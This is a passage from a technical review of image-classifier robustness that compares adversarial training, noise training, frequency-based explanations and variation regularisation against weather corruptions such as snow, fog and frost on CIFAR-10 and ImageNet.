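Their argument is geometric. Think of each CIFAR-10 picture as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Close to a clean picture the network answers correctly, and further out lies the error set, where it answers wrongly. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the two, as it does for a linear classifier, and let d be the distance from the picture to that boundary. Now add Gaussian noise, meaning an independent random number with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary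 can cause an error, and along any single direction the noise has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. An attacker can use a much smaller change because all of it can go in the one harmful direction, whereas noise is spread over thousands of harmless ones. A small error rate in heavy noise therefore implies an adversarial example very close to the clean picture. By the same formula, if adversarial training pushes the boundary out from 0.23 to 0.5, the error rate in the same noise falls from one in 100 to about one in 3.5 million.

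Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any boundary shape. It implies that if the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the noise level. No boundary shape does better than a flat one, so a network can't be very robust to small changes around noisy pictures unless it makes almost no errors in noise.

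Several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken also failed to improve robustness to Gaussian noise, which further supports the link between adversarial and noise robustness. But MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an exception. An adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of noisy MNIST pictures correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round every pixel to black or white, which removes the effect of tiny changes and makes its decision boundary far from flat.

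The argument is harder to apply to snow, because the theorem covers only Gaussian noise. Noise scatters over all 3,072 directions, whereas the whitening step in rendered snow brightens most of the picture at once. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured how far the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C move a picture. Snow moves it by 2.9 on average at the lightest severity and by 12.2 at the heaviest. If a change of 12.2 pointed in a random direction, it would typically move the picture only about 0.2 towards any given boundary, so the picture usually wouldn't cross a boundary 0.5 away. If just 5% of the change's length pointed towards that boundary, the picture would cross it. We can't tell from the geometry which of these is closer to the truth for snow, so it has to be measured.

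### First results on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks released by Mądry and colleagues, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with their own network, which they trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They averaged accuracy over five severities. Their 15 corruptions did not include frost.

| Training | Snow | Fog | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
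| Ordinary | 83.3 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 76.3 |
| Adversarial | 82.6 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 87.3 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 81.2 |

The last column supports Ford and colleagues' thesis, but the weather columns mostly do not. Adversarial training raised the overall average by nearly five points because accuracy improved on noise, blur and compression. Accuracy on snow stayed roughly the same, and accuracy in fog fell by almost 18 points. In the heaviest fog, the adversarially trained network classified 44.2% of images correctly, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues report the drop in fog themselves and say that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

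Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to snow, but its lower accuracy on clean pictures cancels the whole benefit. The adversarially trained network scores about 87% on clean pictures and loses less than five points on snowy ones, while ordinary networks start from 95 or 96% and lose 11 or more.

### The frequency explanation

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) examines whether spatial frequency can explain why adversarial training helps in noise but hurts in fog. A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road. Narrow, high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and anything else that changes from one pixel to the next. Most of the content of natural photographs is in the low frequencies. The changes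 caused by fog and lower contrast are also concentrated there, while pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies.

Networks can classify images using either fine detail or broad patterns. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies and still got 50% accuracy, using detail almost invisible to people. Ordinary training does not discourage networks from relying on such detail, although slight noise destroys it. Small pixel-level attacks can destroy it too, so adversarial training teaches the network to rely on broader patterns. According to this explanation, the network becomes more robust to noise and blur, which corrupt fine detail, and somewhat less robust to fog, which disturbs the broad patterns it now depends on.

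To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, always with the same total strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both made the network much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the very lowest. When they instead added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

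Snow falls between noise and fog in spatial frequency. The best evidence for this comes from networks that Yin and colleagues trained with a filter applied to their input images. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes the most gradual changes across the image.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Shot noise | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 85.1 | 90.0 |
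| With low-pass filter | 92.4 | 74.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| With high-pass filter | 93.8 | 53.7 | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.6 |
| Gaussian noise training | 93.7 | 92.3 | 88.4 | 71.9 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 89.4 | 94.6 |

(Shot noise is a grain like that of photographs taken in poor light. AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes.)

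Removing fine detail raised accuracy in snow by nearly two points but lowered clean accuracy by four. Removing broad variation lowered accuracy in snow by almost six points. The pattern was stronger for shot noise and reversed for fog. This fits how the code renders snow, with flakes and streaks as fairly fine detail and whitening as a broad change in brightness and contrast. A network that doesn't use fine detail can therefore be unaffected by some of the flakes, but the whitening still lowers its accuracy.

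The adversarially trained network here is almost certainly the one that Ford and colleagues tested, since the two papers' scores for snow, fog and brightness agree to within a tenth of a point. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence about adversarial training. In snow, this network scores 0.7 points below the ordinary network in one paper and 2.5 points below it in the other. These deficits are not far outside normal variation, since the two ordinary networks were trained separately and their snow scores differ by nearly two points.

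The frequency explanation fails notably for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with exactly the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency alone explained robustness, this network should have done well in fog. Its accuracy in fog instead fell from 90.0% to 75.5% on average, and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest severity. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but would lose too much information by ignoring broad patterns, because photographs carry so much of their information in low frequencies.

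Loss of contrast may also be part of the explanation. An attacker who can change every colour value by 8/255 can brighten the dark side of an edge and darken the light side, which erases any edge with a brightness step below 16/255, or about 6% of the range. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from relying on faint edges. The heaviest fog in ImageNet-C cuts a photograph's contrast to a quarter, which turns a clear 20% step into a 5% one. Fog noise adds cloudy variation without this loss of contrast, which may be why training on fog noise did not help.

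### A smaller attack in training

Most early comparisons used networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, typically ℓ∞ changes with a radius of ε = 8/255. Kireev and colleagues objected that nobody had adjusted this radius for corruptions. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. A larger radius makes the network more robust to attack but less accurate on clean pictures, and past a certain point the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain.

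ℓ2 training did slightly better, with a best average of 83.4% at ε = 0.1. The weather results by radius are as follows.

| ℓ2 radius in training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 82.8 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 78.2 |
| 0.05 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| 0.08 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 83.1 |
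| 0.1 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 92.0 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 90.2 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 79.0 | 73.7 |

(The paper gives the first two snow figures in the opposite order here, but 82.8% for the ordinary network elsewhere. The column averages come out right only with the order shown.)

Accuracy on snow and frost improves up to a radius of about 0.08 and then falls. At 0.5, the radius Dai and colleagues use for ℓ2 training, accuracy on both is already below that of the ordinary network. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog at every radius, by almost two points with the smallest attack and by 27 at 0.5. The radius with the best overall average is 0.1, but it lowers accuracy on fog by 11 points.

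Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 adversarial training improves every category of corruption, including weather, but their figures do not support this for weather. Average accuracy over snow, frost, fog and brightness is 86.3% for the ordinary network and 85.8% for the network adversarially trained at radius 0.1. The weather average is highest at 0.01, the smallest radius they tried, where it is only one point above ordinary training. It would be fairer to say that adversarial training improves accuracy on snow and frost but reduces it on fog.

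The gain in snow looks real. Kireev and colleagues repeated a closely related training method with three random seeds, and its average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, though this is weak evidence about any single corruption. They chose the radius using the test corruptions, which could inflate the results, but using the benchmark's four spare corruptions led to the same ℓ2 radius. A wider 28-layer network gained as much overall, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

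It is still surprising that training with a radius of 0.1 matters, because snow moves an image 29 to 122 times as far and robustness to attacks does not extend much beyond the training radius. Following Ford and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest part of the decision boundary away from an image also increases the boundary's average distance from it. They acknowledge that the situation is more complex for varied corruptions than for Gaussian noise.

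### Why ImageNet gives a worse answer

Kireev and colleagues ran the same search over radii on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes with full-sized photographs, and found much smaller gains. Average accuracy over the corruptions rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training, compared with a gain of nine points on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean pictures barely fell.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained networks that other groups had published for the full ImageNet, without adjusting the perturbation radius.

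| Network | Training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 32.5 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 68.0 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 24.4 | 25.6 | 5.8 | 51.1 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 38.7 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 71.2 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | Adversarial | 42.0 | 40.4 | 4.6 | 58.8 | 35.0 |

Both adversarially trained networks are close to useless in fog. In snow, the smaller one loses eight points and the larger one gains three. That gain may not come from adversarial training, because the larger network also has a denoising component, which might help with snow on its own. These results are consistent with the ImageNet-C scores of Kaufmann and colleagues, whose adversarially trained ResNet-50 models did worse than an ordinary one.

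The large radius explains part of this, but not the small gains on ImageNet-100, where Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius. Those gains may be small because the test is much harder. ImageNet-C whitens photographs far more heavily than CIFAR-10-C, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only a third of the snowy pictures correctly, compared with more than four-fifths for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training mainly teaches the network to ignore faint detail, which helps little when whitening has erased the bright parts of the picture.

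Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured which frequencies a network responds to by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient, which PGD also uses. They found that each network was consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. If adversarial training works by shifting this sensitivity, there is little reason to expect the same shift to help equally on 32-pixel and 224-pixel pictures.

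### Training on noise

If the benefit in snow comes from ignoring fine detail, then training with random noise, which takes much less computation to produce than an attack, might work as well. It did on CIFAR-10, where Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network reached 87.3% accuracy in snow. That was better than their adversarially trained network and about equal to the best result Kireev and colleagues got with small attacks. Noise training also had the same weakness in fog as adversarial training.

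Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 overfits to that noise level, which they call σ-overfitting. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, so the network did worse on pictures with less noise than it had trained on. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise of a given σ has about the same length, here 2.8, so the noisy copies of a picture form a thin shell around it. Training lowers the loss on this shell, but not necessarily inside it. Adversarial training avoids this overfitting because the attack searches the whole ball of allowed changes around the picture, and probably also because the ball is so small.

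Leaving half of each training batch clean reduces σ-overfitting. With this change and a retuned noise level, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Accuracy in fog rose from 71.5% to 78.7%, still ten points below ordinary training. Accuracy stayed at about 86% in snow and at 87.2% in frost, so σ-overfitting evidently does little harm for those two corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues applied the same half-and-half scheme to the full ImageNet by fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50. They tuned σ and found that 0.5 worked best, which is very heavy noise for colour values between 0 and 1. Average accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss on clean pictures. Earlier studies had found little or no such benefit. Speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness, also helped.

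Adversarial noise training (ANT) trains the classifier to resist noise from a small second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into noise and learns to make the classifier fail. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate change for each photograph, but the generator doesn't receive the photograph as input, so it can only learn a harmful distribution of noise, with a fixed overall magnitude. A fresh generator replaces the current one at regular intervals. In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier generators so that the classifier remains resistant to them.

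In the basic version, ANT 1×1, the generator handles each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels receive unrelated noise. In ANT 3×3, one of the generator's layers takes in a three-by-three patch of pixels, so neighbouring pixels can brighten or darken together and form small blotches. Rusak and colleagues made this change with rain and snow in mind.

| Training (ResNet-50, ImageNet-C) | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
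|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33 | 38 | 46 | 68 |
| Speckle noise | 34 | 41 | 46 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 35 | 44 | 44 | 68 |
| ANT 1×1 | 36 | 46 | 44 | 70 |
| ANT 3×3 | 39 | 46 | 44 | 69 |
| AugMix | 40 | 44 | 47 | 69 |
| Stylised photographs | 41 | 42 | 47 | 67 |
| Stylised photographs and Gaussian noise | 48 | 49 | 57 | 67 |
| Stylised photographs and ANT 1×1 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 69 |
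| Stylised photographs and ANT 3×3 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 68 |

(Stylised photographs are training pictures repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which makes texture a poor guide to the object.)

Allowing blotches in the noise raised accuracy in snow from 36% to 39% and barely changed it in frost and fog. Rusak and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise looking like snow, which is plausible because the ImageNet-C code makes snowflakes by enlarging random dots into blobs. But they also roughly halved the permitted length of the noise in ANT 3×3, so the comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the blotches. Once stylised photographs are part of the training, plain Gaussian noise gives the same 48% in snow as ANT 3×3, so resemblance to snow can add a few points but is apparently not necessary.

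The larger gains in the table come from combining noise with stylised photographs. This is also the only kind of training here that clearly improves results on fog, by as much as 11 points. Training with noise helps a network ignore fine disturbances, and training with stylised photographs helps it cope with changed colours and textures, so it makes sense that the combination would cover more of the changes weather causes.

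Training on noise also makes a classifier slightly more robust to adversarial attack, as the geometric argument predicts. Under a very small ℓ∞ attack, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 28.6% after ANT 1×1 and 58.5% after adversarial training. The link between robustness to attack and robustness to corruption is fairly well supported as long as the corruption is noise.

### Changing features instead of pixels

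The trouble with fog suggests that small pixel changes may be the wrong thing to train on. One alternative is to measure the size of a change in a way that corresponds better to what people see. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two pictures by running both through a network and measuring how much the features differ:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2,$$

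where φ_l(x) stands for the features in layer l and α_l for the weight given to that layer. Frost shows why this might be better than ℓ2 distance. As frost gets heavier on CIFAR-10-C, the ℓ2 distance from the clean picture rises, peaks at the third severity and falls again, while the LPIPS distance keeps rising.

Training against the worst change within an LPIPS limit is slow because PGD would have to project back into a region defined by a neural network. Kireev and colleagues' relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) instead adds harmful changes directly to the features in several layers and limits the ℓ2 length of each change. It doesn't require that a real image could produce those features. With this relaxation, a single gradient step is enough, and training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier LPIPS method.

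RLAT raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.4% to 84.1%, but none of that gain came from the weather group.

| Training (CIFAR-10) | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 74.6 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 92.0 | 83.4 |
| RLAT | 86.2 | 87.0 | 76.7 | 91.5 | 84.1 |
| AdvProp | 86.9 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 92.8 | 82.9 |

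AdvProp is clearly the best of the four for weather. It trains on clean and attacked pictures together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation, with a separate average and spread for the features. At test time the network uses only the clean settings. AdvProp keeps the full gain in snow and nearly all the gain in frost, and loses only 0.3 points in fog. Kireev and colleagues pay little attention to these results, since AdvProp is slightly behind on the overall average, but they show that training on small pixel changes need not cause a large loss in fog.

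Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, attack the averages and spreads themselves. Earlier work on style transfer had shown that these statistics carry much of a picture's style, including its colours and lighting. Their method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), takes the features f from an early part of a trained network, with average μ and spread σ in each channel, and replaces them with

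$$f'=\delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu)+\delta_\mu\,\mu.$$

The multiplier δ_μ shifts the channel's average, and δ_σ scales the variation around it. PGD searches for the multipliers that increase the loss most, within a limit ε on their distance from 1. In the main experiments ε was 1.1, so the attack could more than double the variation in a channel or remove it. The trainer then fine-tunes the later layers for 20 epochs on both the clean and the altered features, again with separate batch normalisation for each.

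Fog similarly raises the average brightness of pixels and shrinks the variation around it, so AdvBN is a more natural preparation for fog than a 3% change in colour values. On ImageNet-C, AdvBN lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 72.7%, and that of a network trained with AugMix from 68.4% to 64.6%. These figures are averages over 15 corruptions, so they don't show how the error changed on snow, frost or fog.

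As a comparison model, Shu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training on pixels, using separate batch normalisation for the attacked pictures. Its mean corruption error fell to 73.7%. By contrast, Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was ten points less accurate than an ordinary one, although it too was trained on attacked ImageNet photographs. The most likely reasons for the difference are the separate normalisation, starting from an ordinary model and the strength of the attack, but none of these experiments isolates their effects.

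### Results from 2025

Two papers from 2025 report both adversarial and corruption results, and neither overturns the earlier findings. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an experiment on vision transformers whose features pass through a bottleneck of adjustable width. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell with it. Adversarial robustness was low at every width. The paper presents this as evidence that vulnerability to attack has a cause other than a general lack of capacity. The experiment shows that corruption accuracy can change by 27 points without a matching change in adversarial robustness, which a strict version of Ford and colleagues' claim would not predict. But adversarial robustness was already so low that it had little room to fall, so this is a weak test of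 whether the two would change together in a well-defended network.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. The best of them beat standard adversarial training by 0.57 points, averaged over 19 corruptions and five severities. Kireev and colleagues gained four points on the same benchmark by reducing the attack radius from 0.5 to 0.1. Attack strength therefore seems to matter more than the choice between recent variants of adversarial training.

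## Variation regularisation: definition, theory and limits

Training against a stronger attack can make a classifier less robust to other kinds of attack. Kaufmann and colleagues found this in 2019 with ℓ∞ training on 100 ImageNet classes. Raising the radius from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the Unforeseen Attack Robustness score against the ℓ∞ attack from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score over six other attacks, including snow and fog, from 42.3 to 31.8. Adding a second attack to the training barely raised the best average, from 50.7 with ℓ2 training alone to 50.9 with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training together, and took twice the computation.

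Variation regularisation (VR) keeps the training attack and adds a penalty that grows as the network's logits vary more across altered versions of the same image, even if it labels all of them correctly. The hope is that logits that stay steady under small pixel changes will also be steady under changes that were not in the training.

### Variation

Dai and colleagues introduced VR in 2022. They split a classifier f into a feature extractor h and a top part g that turns the features into class scores, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The variation of h over a threat model N is

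$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big].$$

The variation is the largest Euclidean distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image, averaged over all images. It does not depend on the correct label y. In most of the experiments, h is the whole network and g is the identity function, so the features are the logits.

Suppose a network has only two classes, "bus" and "tram", and gives a clean photograph of a bus the logits (2, 1). The threat model contains this photograph and two altered versions, with logits (1.5, 1.2) and (2.4, 0.7). The logits of the altered versions are 0.54 and 0.50 from those of the clean photograph and √(0.9² + 0.5²) = 1.03 from each other. The variation for this photograph is the largest of these distances, 1.03. The network classifies all three versions as "bus", but the first alteration reduces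 the lead of "bus" over "tram" from 1 to 0.3, and the second increases it to 1.7. VR penalises both changes, even though the second favours the correct class.

### From the source attack to a larger one

Let S be the source threat model and T the target threat model, which the attacker uses at test time. Write L_S(f) and L_T(f) for the expected worst-case loss under each. The 2022 theory assumes that T contains every image in S and some others, so L_T is at least as large as L_S. Theorem 4.2 limits how much larger it can be. Its core is the inequality

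$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma_G\,V(h,T).$$

Here ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the logits, and σ_G is the Lipschitz constant of g. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, ρ is √2. When the features are the logits, σ_G is 1.

The proof compares the worst version of each image in T with any one version of it in S. The worst loss in S is at least the loss at that version, so the gap for this image is at most the difference between the losses at the two versions. That difference is at most ρσ_G times the distance between their features. Because T contains S, both versions lie in T, so this distance can't exceed the largest feature distance between any two versions in T. Averaging over images gives the theorem.

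The trainer doesn't know T, however, and so can't reduce V(h, T) directly. Dai and colleagues bridge this gap with an expansion function s, which has to satisfy

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor h in the class under consideration. It must also increase with its argument, never fall below it, and approach zero as its argument does. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρσ_G·s(V(h, S)). Lowering the variation over S then lowers the bound, even if the trainer knows neither T nor s.

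An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the clean image, the variation over S is zero for every network, which places no limit on the variation over T. A linear feature extractor stretches changes most in one direction, by some factor k. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains two images 2ε apart in that direction, so the variation is 2εk, which is proportional to the radius. Dai and colleagues prove that linear extractors have a linear expansion function from any ℓp ball to its union with another, as long as the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others.

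Neural networks are not linear, so the researchers looked for an expansion function empirically. For each source attack, they plotted variation over the source against variation over the target for 315 versions of ResNet-18, saved at different stages of training on CIFAR-10. With ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sources, a straight line through zero could be drawn above every point, whether the target was ℓ2, ℓ∞ or StAdv. With StAdv as the source, a straight line fitted badly because target variation rose steeply near zero. These plots make an expansion function plausible, but results from 315 networks can't establish a condition that must hold for every network.

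Dai and colleagues also used the lines to predict the loss on each target. The results for two networks trained on ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 show how loose the theory can be.

| Target attack | Variation over source | Loss under source | Predicted limit on target loss | Measured target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
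| ℓ2, 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| StAdv | 0.78 | 0.64 | 16.51 | 12.26 |
| StAdv | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so a limit of 18.52, or even 4.88, is too loose to be useful. The measured loss for the larger ℓ2 attack exceeds its limit, which is possible only because the variation and the slope of the line are both estimates. The measured losses support VR more than the bounds do. The network with less variation has a higher loss under the source attack but a lower loss under all three targets.

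### Training with the penalty

Adversarial training with variation regularisation, or AT-VR, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training, and the right-hand term is the penalty, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 leaves only adversarial training.

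Each image now needs two searches. PGD looks for the version with the highest loss, as before, and a variant of PGD looks for a distant pair. For an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, this variant works as follows.

1. Make two copies of the image and move each to its own random point in the ball.
2. Compute the distance between the features of the two copies.
3. Move both copies a small step in the directions that increase this distance.
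4. Project both back into the ball.
5. Repeat from the second step, usually ten times, and use the final distance as the penalty.

The two copies need separate random starts because identical copies would have distance zero and give the search no direction in which to separate them. The search may miss the furthest pair, so in practice the penalty is a lower bound on the true variation.

For attacks that don't work on individual pixels, the search adjusts the attack's own settings. With StAdv, it optimises two displacement fields. In 2025, Dai and colleagues kept the optimiser of every attack in their experiments but had it maximise a distance between features or logits instead of the classification loss. For snow, the optimiser therefore searches for the flake intensities that move the logits furthest, whether or not they cause an error.

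AT-VR can take three times as long as adversarial training. A faster version for ℓ2 training uses a single step for both the attack and the distant pair. On CIFAR-10, it reached 10.1% union accuracy over the source attack and four unseen ones, compared with 11.8% for the ten-step version and 0.3% for ten-step adversarial training without VR. The single-step version failed for ℓ∞ training, where a single-step attack is a poor basis for adversarial training anyway. The 2025 experiments use ten steps for the attack and one for the penalty.

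### Results from 2022

The 2022 experiments show that VR works against the kinds of attack Dai and colleagues designed it for. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy before and after adding VR. In the StAdv column, an image counts only if the network withstands both StAdv and the source attack. In the last column, the network must also withstand ReColor, an ℓ∞ attack of size 12/255 and an ℓ2 attack of size 1.

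| Dataset | Source attack | Clean | Source attack | StAdv and source | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 60.9 → 51.5 | 36.0 → 38.3 | 1.8 → 5.1 | 0.4 → 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 88.9 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 83.1 | 1.3 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 6.8 |
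| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |

VR raised accuracy over all attacks in every row and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 9.9 points. The gains on CIFAR-100 were small. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the improvement in accuracy over all attacks was far larger than the differences between seeds. They used test-set accuracy to choose which checkpoint of each network to evaluate, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

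VR does not replace training on the attacks when they are known. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on every attack in the list scored 27.2% over all of them, compared with 11.3% for the network with ℓ2 training and VR.

When ReColor was the source attack, VR also made the network more robust to a longer version of that attack. Without VR, the network had 86.6% accuracy under the ten-step ReColor attack used in training but only 39.1% when the attack took 100 steps. It had evidently learned to resist a weak search rather than the colour changes themselves. With VR, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 72.9%.

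The 2022 tests also used JPEG, elastic and perceptual attacks as targets, but not snow, fog or frost. Dai and colleagues scored each target together with the source attack, so their tests satisfied the theorem's assumption that the target contains the source.

### Distance from the clean image

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR). It measures how far an altered image can move from the clean one, instead of how far two altered images can move apart:

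$$R_{\text{ALR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2,$$

where C(x) is the set of versions that the training attack allows and h(x) now stands for the logits. In the bus example, ALR is 0.54, the distance from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.2), while VR is 1.03. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, and the attack itself can be of any kind, including snow.

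The two penalties are never more than a factor of two apart if C(x) contains the clean image. One of the two points in VR can then be the clean image, so VR is at least as large as ALR. For the other direction, the triangle inequality applies, because going from one altered image to another by way of the clean one can't be shorter than going directly:

$$\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\le\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2+\lVert h(x)-h(x'')\rVert_2\le 2\max_{z\in C(x)}\lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert_2.$$

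Taking the largest value on the left and averaging over images gives

$$R_{\text{ALR}}\le R_{\text{VR}}\le 2R_{\text{ALR}}.$$

For the bus, this gives 0.54 ≤ 1.03 ≤ 1.08. VR is almost twice ALR here because the two alterations move the logits in nearly opposite directions.

The condition about the clean image matters for some kinds of snow. The ImageNet-UA attack can in principle fade every flake completely, leaving the clean image. ImageNet-C snow always whitens the image, so its set of snowy versions doesn't include the clean one. Suppose a network gave every such version of the bus the logits (0, 1.5). Its variation over snow would be zero, though it would classify every snowy bus as a tram. ALR would be 2.06 and would penalise the network.

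Dai and colleagues also tested two cheaper penalties that replace the search with random noise:

$$R_{\text{noise}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h(x_i+z_i)-h(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

In uniform regularisation (UR), each entry of z is equally likely to take any value between −σ and σ. In Gaussian regularisation (GR), z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Neither method needs gradients with respect to the image.

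GR uses noise with σ = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, this noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 11, compared with a limit of 0.5 for the ℓ2 attack, so GR compares the clean image with points about as far away as those in heavy CIFAR-10-C snow. However, the noise changes the image in random directions, unlike snow. The reported value for UR is σ = 2. Noise that large would obscure an image with colour values from 0 to 1, so σ may be on a different scale.

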